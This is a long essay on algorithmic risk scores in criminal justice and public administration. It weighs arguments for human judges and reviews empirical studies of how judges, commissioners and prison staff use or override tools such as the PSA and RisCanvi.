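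Tasioulas also values the reciprocity between judge and defendant, who live under the same law and each use reason to work out what it requires. A reviewer on Jotwell makes a related point about juries. Because jurors could one day be on trial themselves, the reviewer considers a jury trial a democratic act even when a professional judge would have reached the same verdict.

Defenders of machines can reply that somebody always chose the tool and can answer for that choice. Tasioulas accepts this but distinguishes it from standing behind a decision about one person. The official who bought the county's software can explain the purchase, but she has never heard of A. (Whether anyone is to blame when such a decision goes wrong is a separate question.)

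Few defendants meet the kind of judge that Tasioulas compares with machines. A busy bail court may give A two minutes. Huq suggests that it can be humiliating to have a powerful stranger rank you and discuss your failings in public, and that an impersonal decision might protect dignity better. Sparks and Jayaram go further in *Rule by Automation* (2022), arguing that automation can make people freer and more equal by removing an official's discretion over them. Discretion does give officials power, but automation can move that power to someone else. In Louisiana, prisoners no longer depend on the parole board's opinion of their rating, but they do depend on whoever approves the tool.

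Tasioulas answers that real judges can at least live up to the ideal, which gives people something to hope for. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, add that the flaws of human decisions don't by themselves make machines an improvement, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Both points are fair, but hope does little for a defendant whose judge doesn't listen. The argument supports giving judges enough time to listen at least as much as it supports keeping machines out. Tasioulas does not claim that answerability and reciprocity always outweigh accuracy, speed or cost.

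### Mercy and exceptions

Some of A's hopes may have nothing to do with the forecast. A might accept that the risk is 35% and ask the judge to be lenient anyway.

Huq thinks mercy is a poor basis for a right, because nobody is entitled to it. Volokh would have the panel in his contest assess compassion too. If the panel finds the machine's judgments more compassionate than those of human judges, he sees no reason to object that the machine feels nothing.

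Huq's point is correct about receiving mercy but less convincing about asking for it. A prisoner has no right to a pardon, but a state that refused to read any petitions would deprive him of something. Whether the reader must be human then depends on Volokh's contest. A risk score could not enter that contest because it cannot receive a plea.

Mercy also differs from what lawyers call equity, which means departing from a rule because it would produce an injustice that its drafters did not foresee. Tasioulas argues that such exceptions respond to objective reasons and are not random variation, or "noise". The New York court that stopped a murderer from inheriting made such an exception to prevent an injustice, not out of pity.

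Huq answers that the law often limits the relevant facts to a closed list, and then a person has nothing useful to add. Louisiana's parole law works this way, so Calvin Alexander's disabilities and training did not count. But the existence of a closed list doesn't show that the legislature was right to choose one, and Alexander's case is a reason to think it was wrong.

### How people rate human and machine judges

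Volokh accepts that public opinion could defeat his proposal. If people don't regard machine judges as legitimate, that may be reason enough to reject them, even if the public is being irrational.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which ordinary people considered proceedings before a human judge fairer than the same proceedings before an AI. The gap narrowed when the AI held a hearing and gave a decision that people could understand. It seemed to come mainly from beliefs about how accurate and thorough the decision was, and less from doubts about whether the judge understood the litigant. If so, much of the preference for human judges could disappear once people believed that machines were more accurate.

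That would not explain the preference of offenders the psychologist Mandeep Dhami has worked with. Tasioulas quotes her as saying that they prefer a human judge, even knowing that the human might make more errors. Dhami, who studied the London magistrates, would herself prefer the algorithm. Her report is an anecdote and the experiments were hypothetical, so neither is much evidence of how people would react to a real sentence.

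Preferences can also change quickly. Volokh cites American polls in which approval of in vitro fertilisation rose from 26% in 1969 to 60% in 1978, the year the first baby conceived that way was born. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that public demand for human decisions may eventually give way to demand for AI decisions. The preference for human decisions is still a reason to go slowly while it lasts, because people who believe an official has heard them may be more willing to obey the law. Huq notes that researchers have recently challenged the evidence for this effect.

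### When the judge only confirms the score

Most legal systems keep a person in charge, but that person might do no more than agree with the software. Nevada planned to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee would review each draft and either sign or revise it. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the aim was to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. Five minutes may be enough to spot an obvious mistake, but hardly enough to read a transcript and form an independent view.

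The arguments for a human decision differ on whether it is enough for a person merely to confirm the result, and on whether a judge who thinks for herself may see the score.

| Reason for a human decision | If the judge only confirms the score | Does it forbid the score as information? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual justice | Lost, because nobody looks for missing facts | Only as proof of what someone did |
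| Reasons open to dispute | Lost, unless another official will hear the dispute | Only if the person can't examine how it works |
| Answerability | Survives in form | No |
| Mercy and exceptions | Lost, because nobody considers them | No |

A named official is still formally answerable, because she signed the order and others can question her. But she can confirm only that she followed the procedure. If A asked why the decision was right, she would have to refer to the score, and she would be in much the same position as the official who bought the software.

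None of the four reasons is a general argument for hiding a good forecast from a judge. The best case for hiding one comes from Sonja Starr, the law professor who objected to Louisiana's parole rule. In *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (2014), she argues that sentencing tools violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection when they count demographic and socioeconomic facts. On this view, a formula that counts poverty against a defendant discriminates, and a judge who gives its score only a little weight still discriminates a little. A developer could remove those facts, as the PSA's developers did with race, so the objection applies to particular tools rather than to scores in general.

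Starr also disputes the premise that scores predict better than judges, and found no compelling evidence for it in sentencing. Later evidence from other settings favours the scores. Huq cites a 2016 study in which Berk, Sorenson and Barnes estimated that following a machine's forecasts at domestic violence arraignments could cut repeat offending among released defendants from 20% to 10%.

Her remaining objection applies even to an accurate score. Starr's randomised experiment with fictional cases suggested that a score makes people give more weight to the risk of reoffending, relative to the other purposes of a sentence. If real judges respond the same way, a judge could keep full legal authority, read the score carefully, and still pass a sentence that depends more on risk than the law provides for.

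## Do judges decide better when they see a score?

Starr tested her worry about scores by having people decide fictional cases. Other researchers have studied working judges. They usually compared decisions before and after a court adopted a tool, but in one county they chose at random which hearings would have a score. Scores changed some decisions in these courts, but there is little sign that the decisions improved.

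A tool may predict what defendants will do, and most do so to a modest degree. It may also predict better than judges, and judges who see its scores may decide better than they would without them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that none of these three claims follows from another. A tool can have some predictive power and still predict less accurately than a judge, and a tool that predicts more accurately than a judge has no effect on her decisions if she disregards it.

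### Why judges are hard to grade

If a judge jails Defendant A, whose score is 5, nobody will ever find out whether A would have stayed out of trouble if released. Court records contain outcomes only for people judges released, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Released defendants who also scored 5 may be a poor guide to how A would have behaved, because the judge may have jailed A for a reason that is not in the database, such as a threat against a witness. In that case, A was probably more dangerous than they were.

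Whether judges appear to do better than a risk score can depend entirely on how researchers assume jailed defendants would have behaved if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared bail judges in a large American city with the city's own risk score. They first assumed that every jailed defendant would have behaved well, then that every one would have offended or missed court. Across these two assumptions, the share of judges who did worse than the score ranged from 0% to 98%.

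The other obstacle is that judges may have aims the researcher does not measure, which are called omitted payoffs. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges in Virginia were systematically lenient with young offenders, who are more likely than older ones to reoffend. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they think the young deserve less blame. A researcher who counts only new offences would record this leniency as bad prediction.

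### Judges against formulas

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues tried to get round both obstacles in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using about 758,000 bail cases from New York City. They chose bail because the law required judges to consider only what a defendant might do before trial, which left judges less room to pursue other aims.

To deal with the missing outcomes, the researchers compared strict and lenient judges who saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 people and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers could start with the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour was on record, and remove the 10 whom a computer model rated riskiest. They could then compare how many of the remaining 80 missed court with how many of the strict judge's 80 did. For people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried a range of assumptions.

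In these simulations, the model could cut misconduct, mostly missed hearings, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more misconduct. The extra people jailed by strict judges came from all levels of risk, not just the next riskiest. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and jailing low-risk people accused of something serious. A model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, probably because it copied their habits without their inconsistency.

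According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges want and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Letting a model decide the kinds of case where those mistakes occurred improved outcomes, but whether letting it decide every case did so depended on how one weighs jail against misconduct. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that such studies still exaggerate judges' errors, because a reluctance to jail teenagers probably affects bail decisions too, whatever the law says.

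No judge in New York saw the model's predictions, so the results describe what might happen if software replaced judges, which most legal systems forbid.

Angelova and colleagues studied judges who did have a score, along with a recommendation to release or detain. The judges often overrode the recommendation, meaning that they departed from it. A judge might do this because she wants to release more people in general, or because she disagrees about which people are risky. To isolate the second reason, the researchers compared each judge *j* with a rule that releases as many people as she does but always picks those with the lowest scores:

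$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

Here $M_j$ is the share of the judge's released defendants who miss court or are arrested again, and $M_{s(j)}$ is the estimated share under the rule. If a judge releases 80 people and 14 of them miss court or are arrested again, $M_j$ is 17.5%. If only 12 of the 80 people with the lowest scores would have done so, $M_{s(j)}$ is 15%, and her discretion has raised the share by 2.5 percentage points.

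Judges' overrides in the city raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the rule, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done no worse by choosing their overrides at random.

These better judges were similar to their colleagues in age, politics and experience, although fewer had worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the facts behind the score in much the same way, but they differed in how they used everything else. The weaker judges held an out-of-state address against defendants, although it predicted little. They also became more likely to jail low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for serious violence while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic facts such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental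 health, drug use and money.

This strongly supports Meehl's warning that experts make too many exceptions, but it also shows that some judges make them well. A court that banned overrides would lose the good exceptions its best judges make, but a court would have trouble identifying those judges in advance. We can't tell from the study whether seeing the score helped any of the judges, because every judge in the city saw it. A judge who does worse than the score might have done even worse without it.

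### The trial in Dane County

The best way to find out is to withhold the score at random, as Dane County, Wisconsin, did from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The commissioner (the judicial officer who sets bail there) received the defendant's PSA scores and a recommendation based on them in only half of first hearings. In every hearing, she chose between a signature bond, which lets the defendant leave without paying, and cash bail.

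Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases, about 40% of the total. They wanted to count two kinds of error: signature bonds for people who then offended, and cash bail for people who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but the random draw makes it possible to compare. Let *B* be the share of defendants who get cash bail, *N* the share who get a signature bond and then offend, and *p* the share who would offend if everyone got a signature bond. The would-be offenders who got cash bail are then *p* − *N*, so the share who got cash bail needlessly is

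$$B - (p - N) = B + N - p.$$

Nobody knows *p*, but it should be the same in both halves of the trial because assignment was random. It cancels out when the researchers subtract one half's results from the other's.

Seeing the PSA made no significant difference to either kind of error, overall or among men, women, White defendants or non-White defendants. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis by Imai and colleagues, also found little effect overall, though it found hints that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men.

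Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that following the PSA's recommendation in every case would have led to substantially more needless cash bail, with no clear reduction in the other error. Whether this makes the PSA worse than the commissioners depends on how bad each error is. For new arrests, the commissioners clearly did better if one needless cash bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as one signature bond that ends in an arrest. Below that ratio, the data do not show which did better. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the commissioners when the researchers gave it the facts the PSA is based on, though this is weak evidence about current models.

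This need not contradict the finding that most judges do worse than a score, because the two studies tested different things as well as different tools. Angelova and colleagues held the number of releases fixed, so they measured only how well the score ranked people. Dane County's recommendations also included a policy about how much risk justifies cash bail, which was stricter than the commissioners' own.

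*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the researchers' report to the county on the full trial, also found changes in decisions but no significant changes in results. Police made a new arrest in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. Missed hearings, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly either.

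Danser and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The PSA may not have ranked people well in Dane County, where defendants with high and low scores for missing court missed it at fairly similar rates. The type of bail may also have mattered little, since they estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently depending on which kind they got. A weak score could explain both why arrests did not fall and why commissioners got no better at picking out the people who would offend on a signature bond. The small effect of bail could explain only the first result, because whether someone would offend on a signature bond does not depend on whether cash bail would have stopped them.

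### Agreement and influence

Courts and vendors may be tempted to measure a tool's influence by how often judges agree with it. The Dane County trial shows why this is a mistake. These are the figures from the 2024 version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues:

| Decision compared with the recommendation | Commissioner did not see it | Commissioner saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
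| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Commissioner more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Commissioner harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| **Total agreement** | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |

Commissioners agreed with the recommendation in about 70% of cases when they had no idea what it was. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 points, and only that increase measures its influence. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate at which judges followed recommendations they had seen, but it is the rate for those they had not.)

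Much of the agreement would occur even without shared judgement. Without the PSA, commissioners gave signature bonds to about 75% of defendants, and the tool would have recommended them for about 64%. If both had chosen those defendants at random, they would still have agreed in about 57% of cases. Chance agreement is even higher when one outcome is much more common than the other. In the Harris County bail data that Manchanda and colleagues studied, magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of cases, so a tool that always recommended refusal would have matched their decisions equally often.

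The same problem affects surveys. In one from 2019, 79% of American judges said their decisions were always or often consistent with a tool's recommendations, but many might have made the same decisions without it.

### Kentucky and Virginia

Other studies cover far more cases than the trial but rely on changes in policy. In 2011, Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions. Megan Stevenson studied more than a million cases from the state, and Stevenson and Doleac (2018) draw on that work in a policy brief. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and missed hearings and new arrests also rose. Within a few years, judges had largely gone back to their old habits.

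Virginia began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s, to keep those at low risk out of jail and prison. Sentencing guidelines recommended an alternative punishment for anyone who scored below a threshold. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just below the threshold with offenders just above it, who were nearly identical except for the recommendation. Judges incarcerated those just below it 6 percentage points less often and gave them sentences about 23% shorter. Even so, fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative punishment got one.

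Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders whom the policy covered with those it did not, before and after it began. Total incarceration stayed the same, but it rose for people with high scores and fell for people with low ones. If the scores had helped judges identify the most dangerous offenders, reoffending should have fallen, but the researchers found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

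Part of the reason was that judges were lenient towards young offenders, who tend to have high scores. The scores raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, but strictly following the scores would have raised it by 15. If a sentence should reflect blame as well as risk, the judges may have been right to depart from the scores. In the 2024 version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac interpret such departures as a sign that judges had other objectives.

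The scores also gave judges limited information. Even the better tool the researchers tried to build explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. The researchers found no evidence that the policy affected racial disparities statewide. But in the courts that responded most to the scores, sentences rose for Black defendants relative to others, partly because judges were harsher on them than on White defendants with the same score.

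MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants after it adopted the PSA in 2014, with no increase in missed hearings or new charges. But the county changed other policies at the same time and had already been using a different tool, so its results don't show how having a score compares with having none. A 2019 review by Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 studies and found less incarceration and slightly less reoffending where courts used tools. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the Dane County trial deserves more weight, although it covers only one county.

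### Cover for a lenient decision

A score can influence a judge even if she learns nothing from it. If she releases someone who then commits a violent crime, voters and newspapers may blame her, but nobody finds out when she jails someone who would have behaved well. If she is criticized for releasing someone, she can cite a recommendation to release in her defense.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tested this idea in Kentucky. Judges there could already see whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation against money bail for the low and moderate groups, but didn't change how risk was calculated. If judges cared only about the prediction, the recommendation should have made no difference.

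Decisions without money bail rose by about 50% in the low and moderate groups, compared with the high-risk group. Some of that rise could have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the law required them to look. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, Albright put the effect of the recommendation alone at 30 to 40% for defendants near the threshold. Decisions without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points among people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, whom judges could easily recognise as low-risk without software.

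This is good evidence that recommendations themselves affect judges' decisions. It is weaker evidence about why, because Albright did not observe the judges' motives. The judges may have wanted protection from blame, or they may have taken the recommendation as a statement of what the legislature expected.

The idea of cover would also explain an odd result in Virginia. The state scored sex offenders too, and its guidelines used those scores only to permit longer sentences for people at high risk, yet sentences for sex offenders fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges who wanted to be lenient. Several judges told them that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing the wrong person than for jailing the wrong person.

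Some judges say openly that they use risk scores to justify decisions they want to make. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts and watched about 50 hours of hearings in one of them. One judge, given the pseudonym Hall, admitted to using the score as "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". Judges cited scores that supported what they wanted and set aside others with a phrase like "despite the risk score". Another judge, Garcia, dismissed the high score of a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score reflected a long but old record. She also jailed a man with a low score because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine, which the tool did not count.

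Garcia may have been right both times. A judge who knows about the gun has the kind of specific fact that justifies an exception. But if judges mention the score only when it supports their decision, their stated reasons don't reliably show how much it influenced them. This makes a judge's use of a score even harder to check on appeal, which was already difficult in *Loomis*.

Pressure from voters can also make judges more likely to follow a harsh recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The recommendations were no more reliable in election season, so the judges were probably responding to the risk to their own re-election.

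### Obeying scores and ignoring them

Critics of risk scores fear that judges will defer to them too much, a problem known as automation bias. They also fear that judges will ignore the scores, so that a court spends money on a reform and carries on as before.

On average, the evidence suggests that judges give scores too little weight rather than too much. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign in the field studies that judges rely too heavily on scores, and in Kentucky and Virginia the scores' influence faded. Pennsylvania is an extreme case. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), by the philosopher Dasha Pruss, draws on interviews with 23 judges and other officials and reports that judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's new sentencing tool, which some called useless.

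An average can hide cases in which a judge simply follows the score, though. Brown, a judge in Esthappan's study, said that he normally looks for the reasons behind a high score but goes straight to the number when he is in a hurry and has not read the file. How carefully he seems to use scores might therefore depend on whether a study looks at his difficult cases or his busiest mornings. A small average effect could come from judges who give every score a little weight, or from judges who ignore most scores and follow a few completely.

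The size of a score's average effect hardly matters to the people whose cases it changes. In Dane County, Danser and colleagues found that defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest got a signature bond 58% of the time when the commissioner had not seen the PSA and 45% of the time when she had. For about 13 in every 100 of these defendants, then, the commissioner's seeing the PSA meant that they had to find money for bail instead of signing a form. The commissioners had full authority to decide otherwise in each of those cases, and the records don't show which cases they were.

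## What makes human review of a score more than a signature?

The commissioners in Dane County were free to reject the PSA's recommendation, and often did. Staff in prisons and job centres may be just as free to reject a tool's recommendation, but in some agencies they almost never do. That could mean the tool is nearly always right, or that staff sign off on its recommendations without really reviewing them.

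### Staff who rarely disagree

Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009 to rate each prisoner's risk of reoffending, reoffending violently, attacking someone in prison, self-harming and breaking the terms of leave. Psychologists, social workers and other staff answer 10 questions for the short version or 43 for the full one, usually every six months, and the software turns the answers into a rating. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that about a hundred employees called validators then decide whether the rating fits the answers. When a prisoner applies for parole, the judge gets a report that includes RisCanvi's conclusions (Euronews, 2024).

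Published figures on how often staff change a rating differ slightly, but all are low. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' rating matches the software's "in 95% of cases, if not more". Pascual's El País article *RisCanvi* (2021) reports his estimate that staff change only 1% of ratings. The magazine Telos, citing the newspaper La Vanguardia, reports that staff changed the rating in 3.2% of 89,638 uses since 2009. That total must leave out many assessments, because Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024) found about 175,000, counting both short and full ones, in the prison system's records up to the end of 2021.

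Staff still have to decide what to do with a rating. Marian Martínez, a psychologist in the prison service, told El País that a prisoner with a high rating can still get leave, because staff can shorten it or add an electronic tag. So even if validators accept nearly every rating, their colleagues might still think carefully about how to act on it. Whether they do is unknown. The head of Eticas, an organisation that audited RisCanvi from outside, told Euronews that there are no internal data on how staff handle the tool's suggestions.

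Polish job centres are a clearer case of review that changed little. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined which kinds of help they could get, with very little available to those in the third. A clerk could change the profile, but one who accepted it had decided much of the case. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, clerks changed the profile in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, partly because they had little time, feared their supervisors' reaction and believed the computer was objective. Poland abolished the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal objected that the rules on what data to collect were not in a statute.

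The US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, used software that scored how dangerous people were and how likely they were to abscond, then recommended detention or release. Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had removed the option to recommend release, so officers could release someone only by overriding the tool. In a 2020 lawsuit, the New York Civil Liberties Union said that ICE's New York office had released about 47% of people with low risk scores before the change in mid-2017 and 3% afterwards. The software change can't explain all of that fall, since the government also wanted officers to detain more people. But the case shows that an override rate means little without knowing what the tool recommends. If officers had kept releasing the same people as before, their override rate would have risen sharply without any change in how carefully they reviewed cases.

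### When overrides help

Suppose a tool answers yes or no in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 200 of them, and a reviewer overrides it 100 times. Because there are only two answers, overriding a wrong one corrects it and overriding a right one creates a new error. If *E* is the number of errors the tool makes, *k* the number of overrides and *h* the number that hit an error, the final number of errors is

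$$(E - h) + (k - h) = E + k - 2h.$$

| Overrides that hit an error | Tool's errors left | New errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| 50 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| 70 | 130 | 30 | 160 |

Although both reviewers have an override rate of 10%, the one in the top row has increased the number of errors, and the one in the bottom row has prevented a fifth of the errors. Review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right.

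Breaking even is harder than it sounds. The tool is wrong in 20% of cases, so a reviewer who picked 100 cases to override at random would find about 20 errors, as the top row shows. To break even, half of the cases she picks must be errors, which is two and a half times the rate she would get by chance. If the tool were wrong in only 5% of cases, she would have to do ten times as well as chance. A reviewer therefore needs to know more to justify overriding a more accurate tool.

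The formula counts all errors equally, which is a serious limitation when the outcome is rare. Dribia Data Research's audit covered prisoners released in 2015 and followed until 2020, of whom 6.76% returned to prison for a violent offence. The full version of RisCanvi had rated 27.7% of the violent reoffenders and 9.9% of everyone else high-risk. If the same base rate holds for people who had the full assessment, every 1,000 assessments would produce about 19 correct high ratings and 93 mistaken ones, and would miss 49 violent reoffenders. If all errors count equally, staff should override every high rating, because 93 out of 112 are wrong.

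Missing a violent offender is worse than rating a harmless prisoner too high, but on these figures it must be at least five times as bad (93 divided by 19) to justify keeping the high ratings. Whether it is depends on what a high rating leads to, since an electronic tag is a much smaller harm than another year in prison.

On the same figures, staff who change 3.2% of ratings change 32 in every 1,000. Even if every change corrected one of the 142 errors, 110 would remain. Many of those errors are bad luck that no reviewer could have foreseen, so a low rate of changes doesn't prove negligence. But review that changes so few of the tool's ratings can't make them safe to rely on.

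### Misreading a high rating

A reviewer needs to know how often a rating is wrong to depart from it sensibly, and RisCanvi's error rates are easy to misread. An official report from 2014 puts the tool's sensitivity at 77%, meaning that 77 of every 100 people who reoffended had a medium or high rating. Both AlgorithmWatch and Pascual reverse this, stating that 77 of every 100 people with such a rating reoffended. AlgorithmWatch also cites a researcher who found in the same data that 82% of the people predicted to reoffend did not.

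A validator who knew the 82% figure would have far more reason to question a high rating than one who believed the wrong version. Some professionals do seem to overestimate the tool. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) reports that prosecutors tend to give medium and high ratings great importance without allowing for their limits. The outside audit, Eticas Foundation's *Automating (In)Justice*, found that psychologists and lawyers who work with RisCanvi often don't fully understand how it works.

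### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green thinks relying on human oversight is a mistake, even if better training might correct a misreading. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise government tools and argued that people can't do what these policies ask. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and can't tell the two apart. The policies still make officials and the public feel safe, so governments adopt tools they would have rejected without the promise of a human check. On this view, a weak reviewer does harm, because her presence is used to justify a tool that should not be in use.

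Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. An agency would have to show that using the tool is appropriate at all, and produce evidence that the planned form of review works, before the public and its representatives approve the tool's use.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign in the field studies that judges rely too heavily on scores. This addresses the concern that judges will obey scores blindly, but not Green's additional concern that they will override scores in ways that make things worse. Angelova and colleagues found many such overrides, but a tenth of judges did better than the score, which shows that effective review is possible.

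A better reply compares staff who review the tool's scores with staff who have no tool. Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, writes that it is about as accurate as human experts, helps staff be consistent and tends to be more lenient than they are. Camps told El País that rapists often behave very well in prison, which an employee might mistake for a sign of low risk. If Castillo is right, suspending RisCanvi until someone proved that review works could keep more people locked up without making predictions more accurate.

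I think this reply succeeds against suspending a tool that beats the alternative, but it leaves most of Green's argument standing.

It defends RisCanvi on the tool's own merits, whereas Green's target is the idea that a human check can make a bad tool acceptable.

The legal study *El Estado algorítmico* goes further than Green and concludes that the human oversight required by the EU's AI Act is ineffective in practice. That conclusion is premature because the Act's oversight duties don't apply until December 2027, though it may prove correct. The study calls for a "reserve of humanity", meaning that some public decisions should stay with people.

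### How people use advice in experiments

Researchers can test human review more directly in an experiment than a court or prison can, because they can know which advice was wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) in which participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, by Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019), people who saw a risk score predicted better than people who did not, but worse than the score alone. They could not judge their own accuracy or the tool's. The score also raised their estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for White defendants.

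Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call a related pattern selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype and ignoring it when it doesn't. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), they report three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert giving the same advice, so the experiments showed no sign of automation bias. In the second experiment, the 904 participants followed advice more readily when it matched a group stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.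 If so, reviewers can learn to resist a bias, although nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

A larger study is less encouraging. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, tested 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who make hiring or lending decisions. They were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from one designed to be fair. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests first and wanted guidance on when to override the system. A reviewer who sees one applicant at a time may be unable to notice a pattern that appears only across hundreds.

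*A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to RisCanvi. One of the researchers, Antonio Andrés Pueyo, led RisCanvi's development. The 609 participants were 541 members of the public and 68 specialists, some of whom use RisCanvi at work. Each participant read 11 cases based on real prisoners and estimated the risk of violent reoffending. Participants outside the control groups then saw a prediction from an improved version of RisCanvi and could revise their estimate.

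Experts on crime and prisons revised 37% of their answers after seeing the tool's prediction, compared with 26% for members of the public and 13% for data scientists, so experience with prisoners evidently didn't make people ignore the tool. Revising also improved the specialists' average AUC, which measures how well they ranked people by risk, from 0.64 to 0.71. Participants who saw the prediction generally did better than the control groups, but few differences were statistically significant, and the specialist groups were small.

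### Judging before seeing the score

The procedure in that experiment, where the reviewer commits to a view before she sees the score so that the score can't anchor it, is also a common proposal for better review. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar designs in *To Trust or to Think*, where 199 people used an AI to choose healthier ingredients for meals. People relied less on wrong advice when the design made them think first than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation, but they also liked these designs less. But in the bail experiment on the Wisconsin warnings, seeing the prediction before rather than after their first decision made essentially no difference for participants.

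Reviewers' views may not stay independent even if they form them before seeing the score. As Portela and colleagues' participants worked through the cases, their initial estimates moved closer to the machine's, even though they made each estimate before seeing its prediction for that case. They may have been learning which facts matter, or learning to guess the machine's prediction. After a few hundred cases, a validator's "independent" view could largely imitate the tool's output.

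The stronger argument for recording a first view is that it makes review measurable. An agency that stores the reviewer's first estimate, the score, the final rating and the eventual outcome can check how often the score changed the reviewer's mind and whether those changes were improvements. RisCanvi's 3.2% figure doesn't measure either of these.

### Numbers and labels

A label such as "high" doesn't show how likely the outcome is, but evidence on whether showing the probability works better is mixed. Portela and colleagues cite earlier work in which numerical information led to more accurate predictions than labels did, and in which professionals disagreed about where one category ended and the next began. But in one study, people thought the risk of violence was greater when they read it as a frequency, such as 20 in 100, than when they read it as a percentage.

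Portela and colleagues conclude that participants preferred labels and predicted better with them, but their data don't clearly support the second claim. Only one group saw labels alone, and the two groups of the public whose answers improved significantly on revision both saw a number beside the label. Showing both a label and a number is probably safest. For RisCanvi, the most useful number might be the share of past prisoners with the same rating who reoffended, because that is the figure the press accounts got wrong.

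### Reasons, time and authority

In Catalonia, staff must justify raising or lowering a rating with evidence, but they don't have to justify accepting it. The rule discourages careless overrides, which is sensible because many overrides turn out to be mistakes. But it also makes accepting a rating easier than changing it, so a tired validator may ignore a vague doubt to save herself work.

Asking for reasons in both cases would remove that incentive, but it might only produce stock phrases. What people must answer for also seems to matter. In a flight simulation reported in *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), participants who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of the kind that come from trusting the automation. An agency could imitate this by choosing some accepted ratings at random and asking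 the validator to defend them to a colleague who has read the file.

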